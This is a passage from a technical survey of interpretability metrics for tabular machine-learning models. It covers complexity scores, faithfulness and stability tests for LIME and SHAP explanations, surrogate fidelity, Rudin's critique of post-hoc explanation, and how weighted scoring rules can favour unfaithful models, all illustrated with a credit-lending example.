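|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 337.4 | 81 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Decision tree of depth 2 | 417.6 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 256.0 | 81 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
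| Random forest | 167.4 | 81 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees and is too large to work through by hand, while a tree of depth 2 takes at most two comparisons. Yet their interaction strengths (IAS) are almost the same, at 0.25 and 0.22. Only the number of features (NF) reflects how much easier the small tree is to follow. The linear model gets the best possible IAS and main effect complexity (MEC), although a person would need 81 multiplications to reproduce one prediction. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure and that short trees can score as complex.

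The measures are more helpful when two models are equally accurate. On a dataset about abalone, a support vector machine and a random forest had the same error and both used eight inputs. The support vector machine had lower interaction strength (0.12 against 0.30) and straighter main effects (1.0 against 1.7), so Molnar and colleagues suggest that one might prefer it. Small differences are less reliable. They report an interaction strength of 0.02 for an abalone tree that uses one input. A model with one input can't have interactions, so at least one of those two figures must be slightly off.

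They also searched for models that predict the quality of white wine on a scale from 0 to 10, and found 27 with different trade-offs between accuracy and the three measures. The most accurate was wrong by 0.41 points on average, but it used all 11 inputs and had an IAS of 0.64. The best model with only straight-line main effects had no interactions and an average error of 0.58. Molnar and colleagues did not combine the measures into a weighted total. In *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) note that people often can't say how they would trade off objectives before seeing the alternatives, which is a reason to keep the objectives separate.

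### Counting pairs and monotone effects

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, use three related measures, all of them proportions. For a model with *p* available inputs:

- NF = (inputs used) / *p*
- NI = (pairs of inputs that interact) / (*p*(*p* − 1)/2)
- NNM = (inputs with a non-monotone effect) / *p*

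An input has a monotone effect if increasing it never lowers the prediction, or never raises the prediction, whatever the values of the other inputs. Schneider and colleagues note that lenders often require this of credit models. A refused applicant would find it strange if a higher income had counted against her. Monotone effects without interactions are also easy to summarise, because a statement such as "a higher income means a higher score" is then true of everyone.

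In the worked example, the model uses two of its three inputs and one of the three possible pairs interacts, so NF is 2/3 and NI is 1/3. The effect of *b* changes direction with the sign of *a*. If *b* can fall below −2, the effect of *a* also changes direction, and NNM is 2/3. NI does not measure how strong an interaction is. If the formula were 2*a* + 0.01*ab*, NI would still be 1/3, while IAS would drop from 0.2 to 0.000025. However, Schneider and colleagues do penalise chains of interactions. If income interacts with debt and debt with age, they count income and age as interacting too.

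They define all three measures by the model's predictions, but they read NF and NI from the model's internals where they can. They take NNM from the training settings, because tests for monotonicity can be wrong. A boosted-tree model trained without a monotonicity constraint therefore counts as non-monotone in every input it uses, even if all its effects rise steadily. So NNM partly measures whether the developer can guarantee monotone effects, which is valuable to a lender but different from how easily someone can understand the model.

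One of their examples predicts days with high ozone from 72 inputs. They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random high-ozone day above a random ordinary one. XGBoost, a method that combines many trees, reached an AUC of 0.915 when tuned only for accuracy, but it scored 1, the worst possible, on all three measures. Their search found a model with an AUC of 0.906 that used 31 inputs, and another with an AUC of 0.878 that used five, with no interactions and one non-monotone effect. The second model is less accurate but far easier to describe. Schneider and colleagues caution that a model with low scores can still be complex, and that experts must check whether its choice of inputs and constraints makes sense.

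### Cognitive chunks

Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, start from a claim in psychology that people can process about seven pieces of information at once, give or take two. They call these pieces cognitive chunks and combine them into a single score:

*E* = *w*₁/*N*ᵢ + *w*₂/*N*ₒ + *w*₃(1 − *I*)

*N*ᵢ is the number of chunks that go into the model, *N*ₒ is the number in the explanation, and *I* is the interaction strength, from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1 and are equal by default. Islam and colleagues took *I* from a software package. Its documentation, *Interaction function*, treats any variance that separate effects don't explain as interaction.

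Islam and colleagues applied the formula to models that predict mortgage bankruptcy. With the original 30 features, *I* was 0.556, so *E* was about (1/30 + 1/30 + 0.444)/3 = 0.17. Selecting seven features that lenders traditionally consider raised the score to 0.25. Combining these into five features, one for each of the "five Cs" of credit (character, capital, capacity, collateral and cycle), raised it to 0.27. They describe the total gain as a 60% improvement in explainability, but they ran no study with people, so the percentage reflects only a change in the formula's output.

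The formula also fits its premise poorly. If people struggle with more than about seven chunks, the score should change most around seven. But with equal weights, cutting an explanation from seven chunks to five raises *E* by only 0.02, whereas cutting it from two to one raises it by 0.17. The interaction term contributes 0.15 of the original model's total score of 0.17. A model with thousands of features and no interactions would score about 0.33, well above the best of the three bankruptcy models.

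### Renaming income

Suppose the lender's model uses income, and someone renames the column "V17". The model makes exactly the same predictions, so none of the scores can change. The scores for the worked example would be the same whatever its inputs were called:

| Score | Value for 2*a* + *ab* |
|---|---|
| Number of features (Molnar and colleagues) | 2 |
| Interaction strength | 0.2 |
| Main effect complexity | 1 |
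| Share of features used (Schneider and colleagues) | 2/3 |
| Share of pairs that interact | 1/3 |
| Share of non-monotone features, if *b* can fall below −2 | 2/3 |
| Explainability *E*, with two chunks in, two out and *I* = 0.2 (Islam and colleagues) | 0.6 |

But a loan officer now understands less. She could have noticed that the model had an applicant's income wrong, or objected that it gave income too little weight. She can do neither with V17, and the refused applicant can't tell what to change. Islam and colleagues praise their five new features as "intuitive", so they clearly value meaningful names, but their formula has no term for this and would also have given 0.27 if the features had been called V1 to V5.

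The opposite problem arises when a developer combines many inputs into one. Suppose the lender buys a "risk index" that a neural network computes from 200 inputs, and approves everyone with an index below 50. If the index counts as the input, the lender's model uses one feature, with no interactions and a single step as its main effect. It gets nearly perfect scores, although nobody can explain why an applicant's index is 62. A complexity score therefore means little unless the assessor also checks what the inputs are and where they come from.

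One can still defend complexity as a lower bound on effort. An officer who wants to reproduce a prediction exactly has to look up every input that affects it, so a model with 80 such inputs takes 80 look-ups even if every name is clear, and obscure names add to the work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* similarly describes counts of coefficients and tree nodes as "bounds on the cognitive effort", though it does not specify lower bounds. On this view, a bad score is good evidence that a model is hard to follow in full, but a good score does not settle whether it is easy to follow. The scores are also easy to compute, and anyone who runs the same program on the same model and data should get much the same answer.

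The defence works better for counts of features than for interaction strength. With the inputs of the worked example, the function *f* = *ab* has no main effects, so its IAS is 1, yet reproducing it takes a single multiplication. Even the count of features depends somewhat on the reader, since an experienced officer may take in twelve monthly repayment records as one payment history. It takes experiments to establish whether people find models with fewer features easier.

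### Comparing different kinds of model

Molnar and colleagues present the ability to compare different types of model as an advantage of their measures. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a January 2026 benchmark of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, instead treats interpretability as impossible to compare consistently and objectively across model families. It therefore compares linear models only with each other, by number of non-zero coefficients, and trees only with each other, by number of nodes.

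The counts gave clear results within a model family. LASSO, a form of linear regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, used fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression with no significant loss of accuracy. GOSDT, a method that searches for the smallest tree that predicts well, produced trees with fewer nodes than the standard method, but they were slightly less accurate and took about a hundred times as long to train.

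Even these counts can miss differences. The benchmark also included polynomial regression, which adds squares and products of the inputs to a linear model. It is described there as less transparent, both because it had more terms and because those terms are harder to interpret. A count reflects only the first reason, since it gives income and income × debt one point each.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) ranks families of models by computational complexity, or how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions, such as what changes would have reversed one. Under standard assumptions, such questions are harder for neural networks than for a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees. This ranking agrees with the common view that trees are more interpretable, but it compares whole families, so it would not help the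 lender choose between two neural networks. The paper does not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures the complexity of a network's internals. In its worked example, the complexity of a small classifier falls from 2,096 to 1,824 and then to 1,744 as the analysis divides the classifier into more separate parts. The measures of Molnar and colleagues give the same scores to two versions of a network that make identical predictions, even if one has parts that a person could study separately.

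The benchmark's caution seems justified for the lender, because coefficients and nodes take different amounts of work to use. A linear model with 20 coefficients takes 20 multiplications for every applicant. A full tree of depth 5 has 63 nodes, but an officer answers only five questions to reach a decision. The tree is easier to use for explaining one refusal, though the linear model may be easier for checking the whole policy.

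## Scores built from local explanations and white-box surrogates

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a lender can use them to explain the answers of a vendor's model that it can query but not inspect. Some scores for whole models average the quality of many such explanations. Others measure how well a single surrogate, trained to imitate the whole model, fits it. Both kinds of score depend on the explanation method as well as the model.

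### Averaging local explanations

An assessor first samples some inputs, say 100 loan applications, and runs an explanation method on each. She then applies a metric *m* that gives every explanation a number, and averages the numbers:

score(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ *m*(*f*, φ(*x*ᵢ), *x*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the black-box model, *x*ᵢ is one application and φ(*x*ᵢ) is its explanation, a list with one weight φⱼ for each feature *j*. A different sample, explanation method or metric can give the same model a different score.

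Many metrics for faithfulness are deletion tests. If an explanation gives debt as the main reason for a refusal, then replacing the applicant's debt with an average value should change the prediction a lot. In a version called faithfulness correlation, the assessor picks many random sets of features. For each set *S*, she compares the total weight of the features in *S* with the change in the prediction when she replaces them:

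*m* = correlation, over the sets *S*, between Σⱼ∈*S* φⱼ(*x*) and *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* replaced)

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) used 50 random sets of features for each input. Each set contained 30% of the features, and they replaced those features' values with averages from the training data.

The credit applicant from the SHAP example had a prediction of 0.32, with weights of −0.24 for debt and −0.14 for late payments. Suppose the model also receives her age but ignores it, so its weight is 0. Treating one feature at a time as unknown changes the prediction by −0.28 for debt, −0.18 for late payments and 0 for age. The correlation between the weights and the changes is 0.998. Swapping the weights for debt and age would make it −0.97.

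The test uses correlation, which ignores scale, so an explanation with every weight ten times too large would score just as well. Replacing values can also create unrealistic applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and an average mortgage, and the model may behave strangely on them. Other faithfulness metrics handle these choices differently and can rank the same explanations differently.

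A common metric for stability, max-sensitivity, takes the largest movement of the explanation:

max ‖φ(*x*′) − φ(*x*)‖, over inputs *x*′ within a distance *r* of *x*

Lower values are better. In practice, evaluators try a limited number of nearby inputs. Selbæk and Hammer tried 20. A method that gave every applicant the same explanation would get a perfect 0, so the metric is informative only alongside a measure of faithfulness.

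### LEAF

LEAF is a software framework for scoring local explanations that take the form of a weighted sum, as those of LIME and SHAP do. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced it in 2021. The user chooses how many features, *K*, an explanation may contain, and LEAF then computes four metrics for the black-box model *f* and the local surrogate *g*:

- Local fidelity: how well *g* matches *f* on artificial inputs scattered around the real one.
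- Local concordance: how well *g* matches *f* at the real input itself, computed as max(0, 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)|).
- Reiteration similarity: how far repeated runs on the same input select the same features. For two runs that select the sets *A* and *B*, it is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. LEAF averages this over all pairs of runs.
- Prescriptivity: whether the explanation works as a recipe. LEAF finds the smallest change to the input that would bring *g* to the boundary between two decisions, and checks how close *f* is to the boundary there.

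Reiteration similarity falls quickly. If two runs each select four features and share three of them, the result is 3/5, or 0.6.

Prescriptivity, which measures how well an explanation works as a recipe for changing a model's prediction, is the metric closest to what a refused applicant wants to know. In one of the paper's examples, a fictional 49-year-old smoker has a predicted heart risk of 0.81. Following a SHAP explanation, LEAF changed three of her features, including her systolic blood pressure, which it lowered from 235 to 125.5. The model's prediction fell to about 0.49, just below the decision boundary. The example was chosen because it worked well, and the recipes were poor for some types of model.

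The metrics can favor different explanations of the same prediction. A random forest predicted caffeine use from ten personality traits and similar features, and LIME and SHAP each explained the same prediction of 0.72 with four features, though they chose different ones. LIME had higher local fidelity, 0.76 against 0.38. SHAP had higher local concordance, 0.95 against 0.78, gave the same explanation every time, and provided the better recipe. LIME's higher local fidelity is partly built in, because LIME chooses its weights to fit the model's predictions on artificial inputs around the real one, and local fidelity measures that fit.

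LEAF can also compare models. The paper explained 100 inputs 50 times each for each of six types of classifier. On the caffeine data, only linear models, logistic models and random forests reached high local fidelity, and only with LIME. But the linear and logistic models predicted correctly just 58% and 59% of the time. A neural network reached 90% and a support vector machine 93%, but their explanations had very low fidelity with either method. A lender that chose its model by local fidelity could end up with one that predicts badly.

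The linear models had an advantage because a weighted sum can copy a linear model everywhere but can only approximate a curved one. The score therefore partly measures how closely the model resembles the form of the explanation.

Whether LIME or SHAP was more stable depended on the data. SHAP was perfectly stable on the caffeine data because ten features give only 1,024 combinations, few enough for the software to evaluate them all. Above 11 features, the software samples combinations by default, and SHAP's explanations varied between runs on datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features. The paper concludes that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME.

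### Ninety good explanations and ten bad ones

Suppose the lender tests the faithfulness of explanations for 100 applicants, and 90 explanations score 0.9 while the other 10 score 0.1. The mean is (90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1)/100 = 0.82. A second model whose explanations all score 0.82 has the same mean, but none of its applicants gets an explanation as bad as those ten. The median is even less helpful because it is higher for the first model (0.9) than for the second (0.82). The lender would have to look at the lowest scores or the share of explanations below some acceptable level.

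It also matters who the ten are. If the model refused 20 of the 100 applicants and the ten are all among them, the mean is 0.9 for approved applicants and 0.5 for refused ones. Half of the refused applicants, the people who most need an explanation, then get a bad one. The ten might also share a trait, such as irregular income from self-employment, that an average over everyone would not reveal.

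Small samples make this worse. If 10% of applicants get bad explanations, a random sample of ten applicants will include no one with a bad explanation about 35% of the time. Even with 100 applicants, the standard error of the mean in this example is 0.024, so another model with a score of 0.80 might be just as good.

### Fidelity of a global surrogate

The lender could instead train a single global surrogate and check it on applications that it kept out of the training. When the outputs are numbers, the usual measure of fidelity is R²:

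R² = 1 − Σ(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / Σ(*f*(*x*) − *f̄*)²

where *f̄* is the average of the black-box model's predictions. A value of 1 means that the surrogate *g* reproduces *f* exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average. For decisions, one can use agreement, the share of applications on which the two models decide alike. Agreement needs a baseline, as forward simulation does. With an 80% approval rate, a "surrogate" that approves everyone scores 0.8, although its R², with approvals coded as 1 and refusals as 0, is −0.25.

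Interaction strength, from the previous section, is 1 − R² for a surrogate that adds up the main effects. A surrogate can fit better only if it includes interactions. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) tested a variant of SHAP that includes them. Used as a surrogate, it reached an R² of over 0.9 and beat ordinary SHAP and LIME on every dataset, but it took more computing time.

Low fidelity doesn't always mean that the black-box model is complicated. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) trained surrogates on the scores of four real risk models, including the loan ratings of Lending Club, an American online lender, which ran from 2 to 36 in the paper's data. On these ratings, the root mean squared error was 3.27 points for a linear surrogate, 2.60 for a readable model with one curve per feature, and 2.48 for a random forest, which is too complex to read.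 Restricting the surrogate to readable curves therefore reduced fidelity very little.

With COMPAS, every surrogate, including the random forest, was off by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The data came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had obtained COMPAS scores through a public records request, and Tan and colleagues suspected that it lacked some of the inputs that COMPAS uses. To test this, they trained a second model to predict who reoffended. If a useful input is missing, both models should tend to make large errors on the same people. The errors were weakly but clearly correlated for COMPAS (0.10 to 0.13), and close to uncorrelated for the other three risk models. An auditor who sees a low fidelity score should therefore first check whether the surrogate had the same inputs as the black-box model.

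### Fidelity, complexity and coverage

A more complex surrogate can usually match the black-box model better, but fewer people will be able to follow it. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, add a third quantity, coverage, which is the size of the region where the surrogate is supposed to hold. The black-box model's behaviour is simpler within a smaller region, so shrinking the region can increase fidelity without adding complexity, or reduce complexity without losing fidelity. In one illustration, a tree with seven leaves matches 92% of a black-box model's decisions over the whole range of inputs. They expect a tree of the same size to do at least as well within a smaller region.

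A surrogate for a tiny region is nearly useless outside that region. When two surrogates have equal fidelity and complexity, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one with more coverage, because it generalises better.

The choice of region can even reverse an explanation. Suppose the black-box model's output is *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*, where *x* is one feature on a standardised scale, and the applicant is at *x* = 0. The surrogate is the straight line that best fits *f* over the range from −*r* to *r*. Its slope is 3*r*²/5 − 1:

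| Distance covered on each side, *r* | Slope of the surrogate | R² within the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.64 |

The narrowest surrogate implies that increasing *x* would lower the applicant's score, while the widest implies that it would raise the score. Each is the best possible line for its range, with the narrowest accurate for small changes and the widest for the general trend. Poyiadzi and colleagues observed the same kind of reversal in surrogates fitted to a small neural network, where one feature's weight was positive in the widest region and negative in the narrower ones.

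A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the surrogate and the region. In this example, a vendor could raise fidelity from 0.64 to 0.99 just by testing closer to the applicant. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates over a range of distances and showing users how the weights change, instead of looking for one correct distance.

### Equal outputs, different reasons

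Suppose the black-box model scores applicants on income alone, and the surrogate uses only rent. Both features are standardised, and their correlation is 0.95. The best linear surrogate then predicts 0.95 times the rent, and its R² is 0.95², or about 0.90. The surrogate has high fidelity but no faithfulness, because it omits the only feature the black-box model uses. If a refused applicant followed the surrogate and moved to a more expensive flat, its prediction for her would rise, but her black-box score would stay the same.

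This can happen when the auditor's data has no income column, or when the surrogate's form is too restricted to copy the effect of income, so that rent helps to make up the difference. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a real dispute of this kind. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even with age and criminal history included, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear, and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear surrogate could then give weight to race because it cannot represent the non-linear effects of the other two variables.

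Surrogates can also pick the right features. Tan and colleagues tested theirs on a Chicago police risk score, for which the police had published 16 features and stated that the score used only eight. The surrogate had access to all 16 but gave noticeable weight only to those eight. Race and sex were among the other eight. In another test, on a simple score with known weights of 3, 1 and 1, the surrogate recovered the weights and gave 0 to everything else. In both tests the data contained the real inputs and the surrogate was flexible enough to use them properly, but an auditor of a secret model usually can't be sure of either condition.

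One attempted fix is to compare the two models' explanations as well as their outputs. An online catalogue of metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, calls this internal fidelity. The assessor runs SHAP on the black-box model and the surrogate for the same inputs, then counts how many of the top features they share. In the example, the top feature is income for one and rent for the other, so the overlap is zero despite the R² of 0.90. Alternatively, she can compare the changes that would reverse each model's decision.

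Unimportant features can distort a comparison of SHAP values, because their order may be random. *Can we Agree?* (2023), which compared explanations of different models with nearly equal accuracy, therefore used a similarity measure that gives these features little weight. The comparison also depends on the quality of the explanation method. Some versions of SHAP estimate a missing feature from the others, and can assign importance to rent in a model that never uses it. The two lists might then overlap even though the models have nothing in common.

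There is some evidence that models with similar outputs often reach them in similar ways. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) trained many surrogates of one computer simulation and compared them in pairs. Pairs with similar predictions mostly had similar SHAP values too, with a correlation of around 0.85 between the two kinds of similarity. This is reassuring as a general pattern but less so for an individual model, and the study compared the surrogates with each other, not with the simulation.

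### Ranking models by their explanations

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses both feature weights and surrogates to rank models by how explainable they are. The researchers, most of whom work at the London company Holistic AI, have released the metrics as software. They start from the importance of each feature, scaled so that the importances add up to 1.

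Two of their metrics measure how concentrated the feature importances are. The spread divergence measures how far the importances are from being equal, and higher is better. The alpha score is the share of features needed to reach 80% of the total importance, and lower is better. If four features have importances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the first two reach 80%, so the alpha score is 2/4, or 0.5. Adding 16 columns that the model ignores would cut the score to 2/20, or 0.1, without making the model any easier to understand.

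Other scores measure variation. To calculate the fluctuation ratio, one counts how often the curve changes direction in a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as a single feature increases. Rank alignment is the average overlap between the most important features overall and those in separate regions, such as the quarter of cases with the lowest predictions. The overlap is calculated in the same way as LEAF's reiteration similarity.

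For the surrogate metrics, Munoz and colleagues train a decision tree with three levels. Surrogate fidelity is agreement for decisions, and one minus an average relative error for numbers. Surrogate feature stability is the overlap between the features that the tree uses and those it uses after retraining on resampled data. They also report how much accuracy one would lose by using the tree instead of the original model. These are some of their results for a dataset about crime in the United States:

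| Metric | Better | Random forest | XGBoost | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Lower | 0.141 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.181 |
| Alpha score | Lower | 0.089 | 0.129 | 0.158 | 0.485 |
| Fluctuation ratio | Lower | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Rank alignment | Higher | 0.196 | 0.279 | 0.706 | 0.426 |
| Surrogate fidelity | Higher | 0.763 | 0.770 | 0.674 | 0.480 |
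| Surrogate feature stability | Higher | 0.489 | 0.270 | 0.338 | 0.202 |

The random forest comes first on two of the five explainability metrics, linear regression on two and XGBoost on one. The surrogate fidelity scores are odd because linear regression is a white-box model if it has few enough inputs, yet it scores well below two models that combine many trees. Munoz and colleagues attribute this to the linear model's "inherent simplicity". More specifically, the reason is probably that a tree with three levels can output at most eight different values, so it approximates a sloping line poorly. Surrogate fidelity here measures how closely a model resembles a small tree, much as local fidelity in LEAF gave higher scores to models that resemble a weighted sum.

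Low rank alignment isn't necessarily a fault. A credit model might reasonably rely on repayment history for established borrowers and on income for people who have never borrowed. The most important features would differ between the groups, but the model's behaviour would still be easy to describe.

The surrogates were unstable. On a second dataset, about the incomes of American adults, feature stability ranged from 0.19 to 0.32, so the tree used quite different features each time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* lists this instability as a general drawback of global surrogates, since trees with different structures can imitate the same black-box model. An applicant refused a loan could receive a different reason depending on which sample the lender used to train the tree.

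Two further metrics, rank consistency and importance stability, measure how much the importance of each feature varies from one person to another. They are hard to use as published because the definitions give 1 as the best value for both, but the results tables list 0 as the ideal and the discussion treats higher values as worse. Following the definitions would rank the models in the opposite order from following the tables.

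Munoz and colleagues plot the metrics on a radar chart, with one axis per metric, instead of adding them up. They treat a shape close to a regular polygon as a sign of stable, consistent results. But a model that did equally badly on every metric would also produce a regular polygon, only a smaller one. They also recommend the metrics for monitoring, for example to detect a drop in surrogate fidelity after an update. Monitoring seems safer than ranking because it compares a model with its own earlier versions, using the same form of surrogate.

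### Turning explanations into predictors

Selbæk and Hammer start from the idea that if an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They describe this as automated forward simulation, with a fixed formula in place of the person. This avoids the cost of a user study, but they acknowledge that it measures how informative an explanation is, not whether anyone understands it.

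Selbæk and Hammer tested four explanation methods. Partial dependence and ALE already provide a curve for each feature. SHAP and LIME provide weights for individual cases, so the researchers sorted the cases by the value of a feature, divided them into 20 groups, and connected the groups' average weights to make a curve. To predict a new case, they added the heights of the curves at its feature values. They fitted nothing except the overall level, so fitting could not make up for a poor explanation.

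The study covered 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. On each, they trained four types of black-box model (random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines) and repeated the process with different splits of the data. They scored each explanation-derived predictor in two ways: by R² against the black-box model's predictions, and by AUC, which measures how well it ranks real outcomes. These are the averages for the real datasets:

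| Predictor | AUC for real outcomes | R² against the black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 0.917 | – |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 | – |
| From SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| From partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.702 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.883 | – |
| From ALE | 0.870 | 0.713 |
| From LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

The SHAP predictor's R² is within 0.022 of the black-box model's and within 0.005 of that of the additive model, a white-box model with one readable curve per feature. To check that this accuracy came from the content of the explanations, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the heights along each curve. The SHAP predictor's R² fell from 0.798 to −0.416, which is worse than always predicting the mean. They also applied the grouping step to the black-box model's predictions, without any explanation, and the resulting curves did worse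 than those from SHAP, ALE or partial dependence.

The closeness in AUC is less impressive, though, given that a plain linear model trained without using the black-box model reaches 0.883, only 0.012 below the SHAP predictor. On these datasets, many different models rank outcomes about equally well. The R² column is a better guide to how much of the black-box model the explanations convey. By that measure, SHAP misses about a fifth of the variation in the black-box model's predictions. Some of that loss is unavoidable because adding up separate curves can't reproduce interactions between features.

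Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons. The surrogate that used rent instead of income, for example, would do very well on their test. In response, they prove that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of the model. When features are correlated, they argue, one can measure the loss by refitting the curves with a separate multiplier for each and seeing how much R² improves.

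On their artificial data, refitting improved R² by only 1% to 2% when the correlation between features was 0.3. They take this as typical of real tabular data and conclude that dependence has little effect. But the improvement reached 18% for one type of model at a correlation of 0.6, and 59% at 0.85. On their own real datasets, refitting raised the average R² for partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. They had also excluded one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on a support vector machine that it dominated the averages, and they admit that this removed evidence of the problem they were studying. So the measured gap is small for predicting outcomes, but the evidence for faithfulness is weaker than they suggest.

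They list other limits too. For example, an explanation that spread its information over forty features would score well but be useless to a loan officer.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin thinks that developers should use white-box models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. If an explanation matched the black-box model perfectly, she argues, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. A surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong for one case in ten, and people who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation or the model. Even a surrogate with nearly perfect agreement may use different features from the black-box model. On this view, a surrogate doesn't explain the black-box model, and Rudin would rather call its output a "summary of predictions".

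Her argument about features is stronger than her argument about agreement. The lender can run both models on every application to find the one in ten where their decisions differ, and withhold the surrogate's explanation in those cases. But it can't check the surrogate's reasons this way. When the surrogate uses rent and the model uses income, the explanation is wrong every time, even though the decisions nearly always match.

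Rudin also disputes that black-box models are needed for accuracy. When the data consists of meaningful features, as in lending, she finds little difference between complex and simple models. She cites a list of three rules that uses only age and past crimes and predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions much more. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* also calls the superiority of black-box models a myth.

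Some of Rudin's critics reject her standard of truth. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely use idealisations, or deliberate distortions, and that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. Physicists, for example, learn a great deal from frictionless planes. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts approximate explanations if they are presented as approximate and researchers validate them rigorously. Many of the scores in this section would not meet the validation requirement, because they test the surrogate's outputs but not its reasons. Unlike a physicist, who knows that the real plane has friction, a refused applicant has no idea what the surrogate left out. An explanation can also be made to look acceptable while the model relies on something else.

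Other replies are more practical. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that white-box models can't adequately handle many real problems, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, approximations can still improve clinicians' understanding of how a system behaves and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. These claims are about people, so fidelity scores can't confirm them. *No silver bullet* questions the alternative of using interpretable models, since there is no rigorous definition of one and even models called interpretable need explaining.

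Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's position but don't settle the matter. The black-box models were more accurate than the additive model, and their explanations conveyed nearly as much about the outcomes as the additive model did, so a developer could keep the extra accuracy and lose little. But the additive model was only 0.017 behind in AUC, which also fits Rudin's claim that white-box models lose little accuracy on this kind of data. Whether that difference matters depends on the lender's costs and how many people it would affect.

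Selbæk and Hammer's own theory also gives Rudin some support. They show that, for independent features, explaining a complex model with separate curves loses exactly as much information as fitting an additive model to it and discarding the original. But if the black-box model is kept, it still uses interactions to make decisions. It might refuse an applicant because of the combination of high debt and a recent job change, which no set of separate curves would reveal. An additive model has no interactions, so its curves fully account for its decisions.

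## What mathematics shows about combined scores

A lender might measure the fidelity, faithfulness, stability and complexity of two models. Combining these measurements into one score per model requires a formula, and the choice of formula can determine which model scores higher.

### Four ways to combine the same ratings

Suppose two black-box credit models are rated from 0 to 1 on simplicity, stability, accessibility and faithfulness. Model A scores 1 on the first three and 0 on faithfulness. Its explanations are short, stable and easy to obtain, but have nothing to do with how it reaches decisions. Model B scores 0.7 on all four.

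A weighted sum multiplies each rating *q* by a weight *w* and adds up the results, Σ*wq*, where the weights sum to 1. A harmonic mean divides the number of ratings by the sum of their reciprocals, *n*/Σ(1/*q*), and equals 0 if any rating is 0. A sum of ranks adds up each model's places, regardless of the size of the ratings, and the lowest total is best. Minimum thresholds exclude any model that falls below a limit on any criterion.

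| Rule | Model A | Model B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.70 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.70 | B |
| Sum of ranks | 5 | 7 | A |
| Minimum of 0.5 on every criterion | Fails | Passes | B |

A can win on the sum of ranks even when it doesn't win on the weighted sum. If its three good ratings were 0.71 instead of 1, its average would drop to 0.53, but it would still come first on three criteria and win with the lower rank sum, 5 to 7.

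### Good ratings that make up for a zero

A scoring rule is compensatory if a high rating on one criterion can make up for a low rating on another. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves that every weighted sum is compensatory. He studies software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software can copy almost every character correctly and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00.

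Any weighted sum of faithfulness and other criteria, with ratings between 0 and 1 and positive weights that add up to 1, can rank a system rated 0 for faithfulness above one with a positive rating. Let *w* be the weight on faithfulness. A system rated 0 for faithfulness and 1 for everything else totals 1 − *w*. A system rated *b* on every criterion totals *b*. Since *w* is less than 1, *b* can be positive but smaller than 1 − *w*, which gives the first system the higher total.

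With four equal weights, 1 − *w* is 0.75, so A beats B. Raising the weight on faithfulness to 0.4 would put B ahead, by 0.70 to 0.60, but A would still beat a model that scored 0.55 on every criterion. Lonkar's result shows only that such pairs exist. They would be rare in practice if scores on the criteria tended to rise and fall together. But simplifying an explanation can make it less faithful, so models that score higher on simplicity may well score lower on faithfulness.

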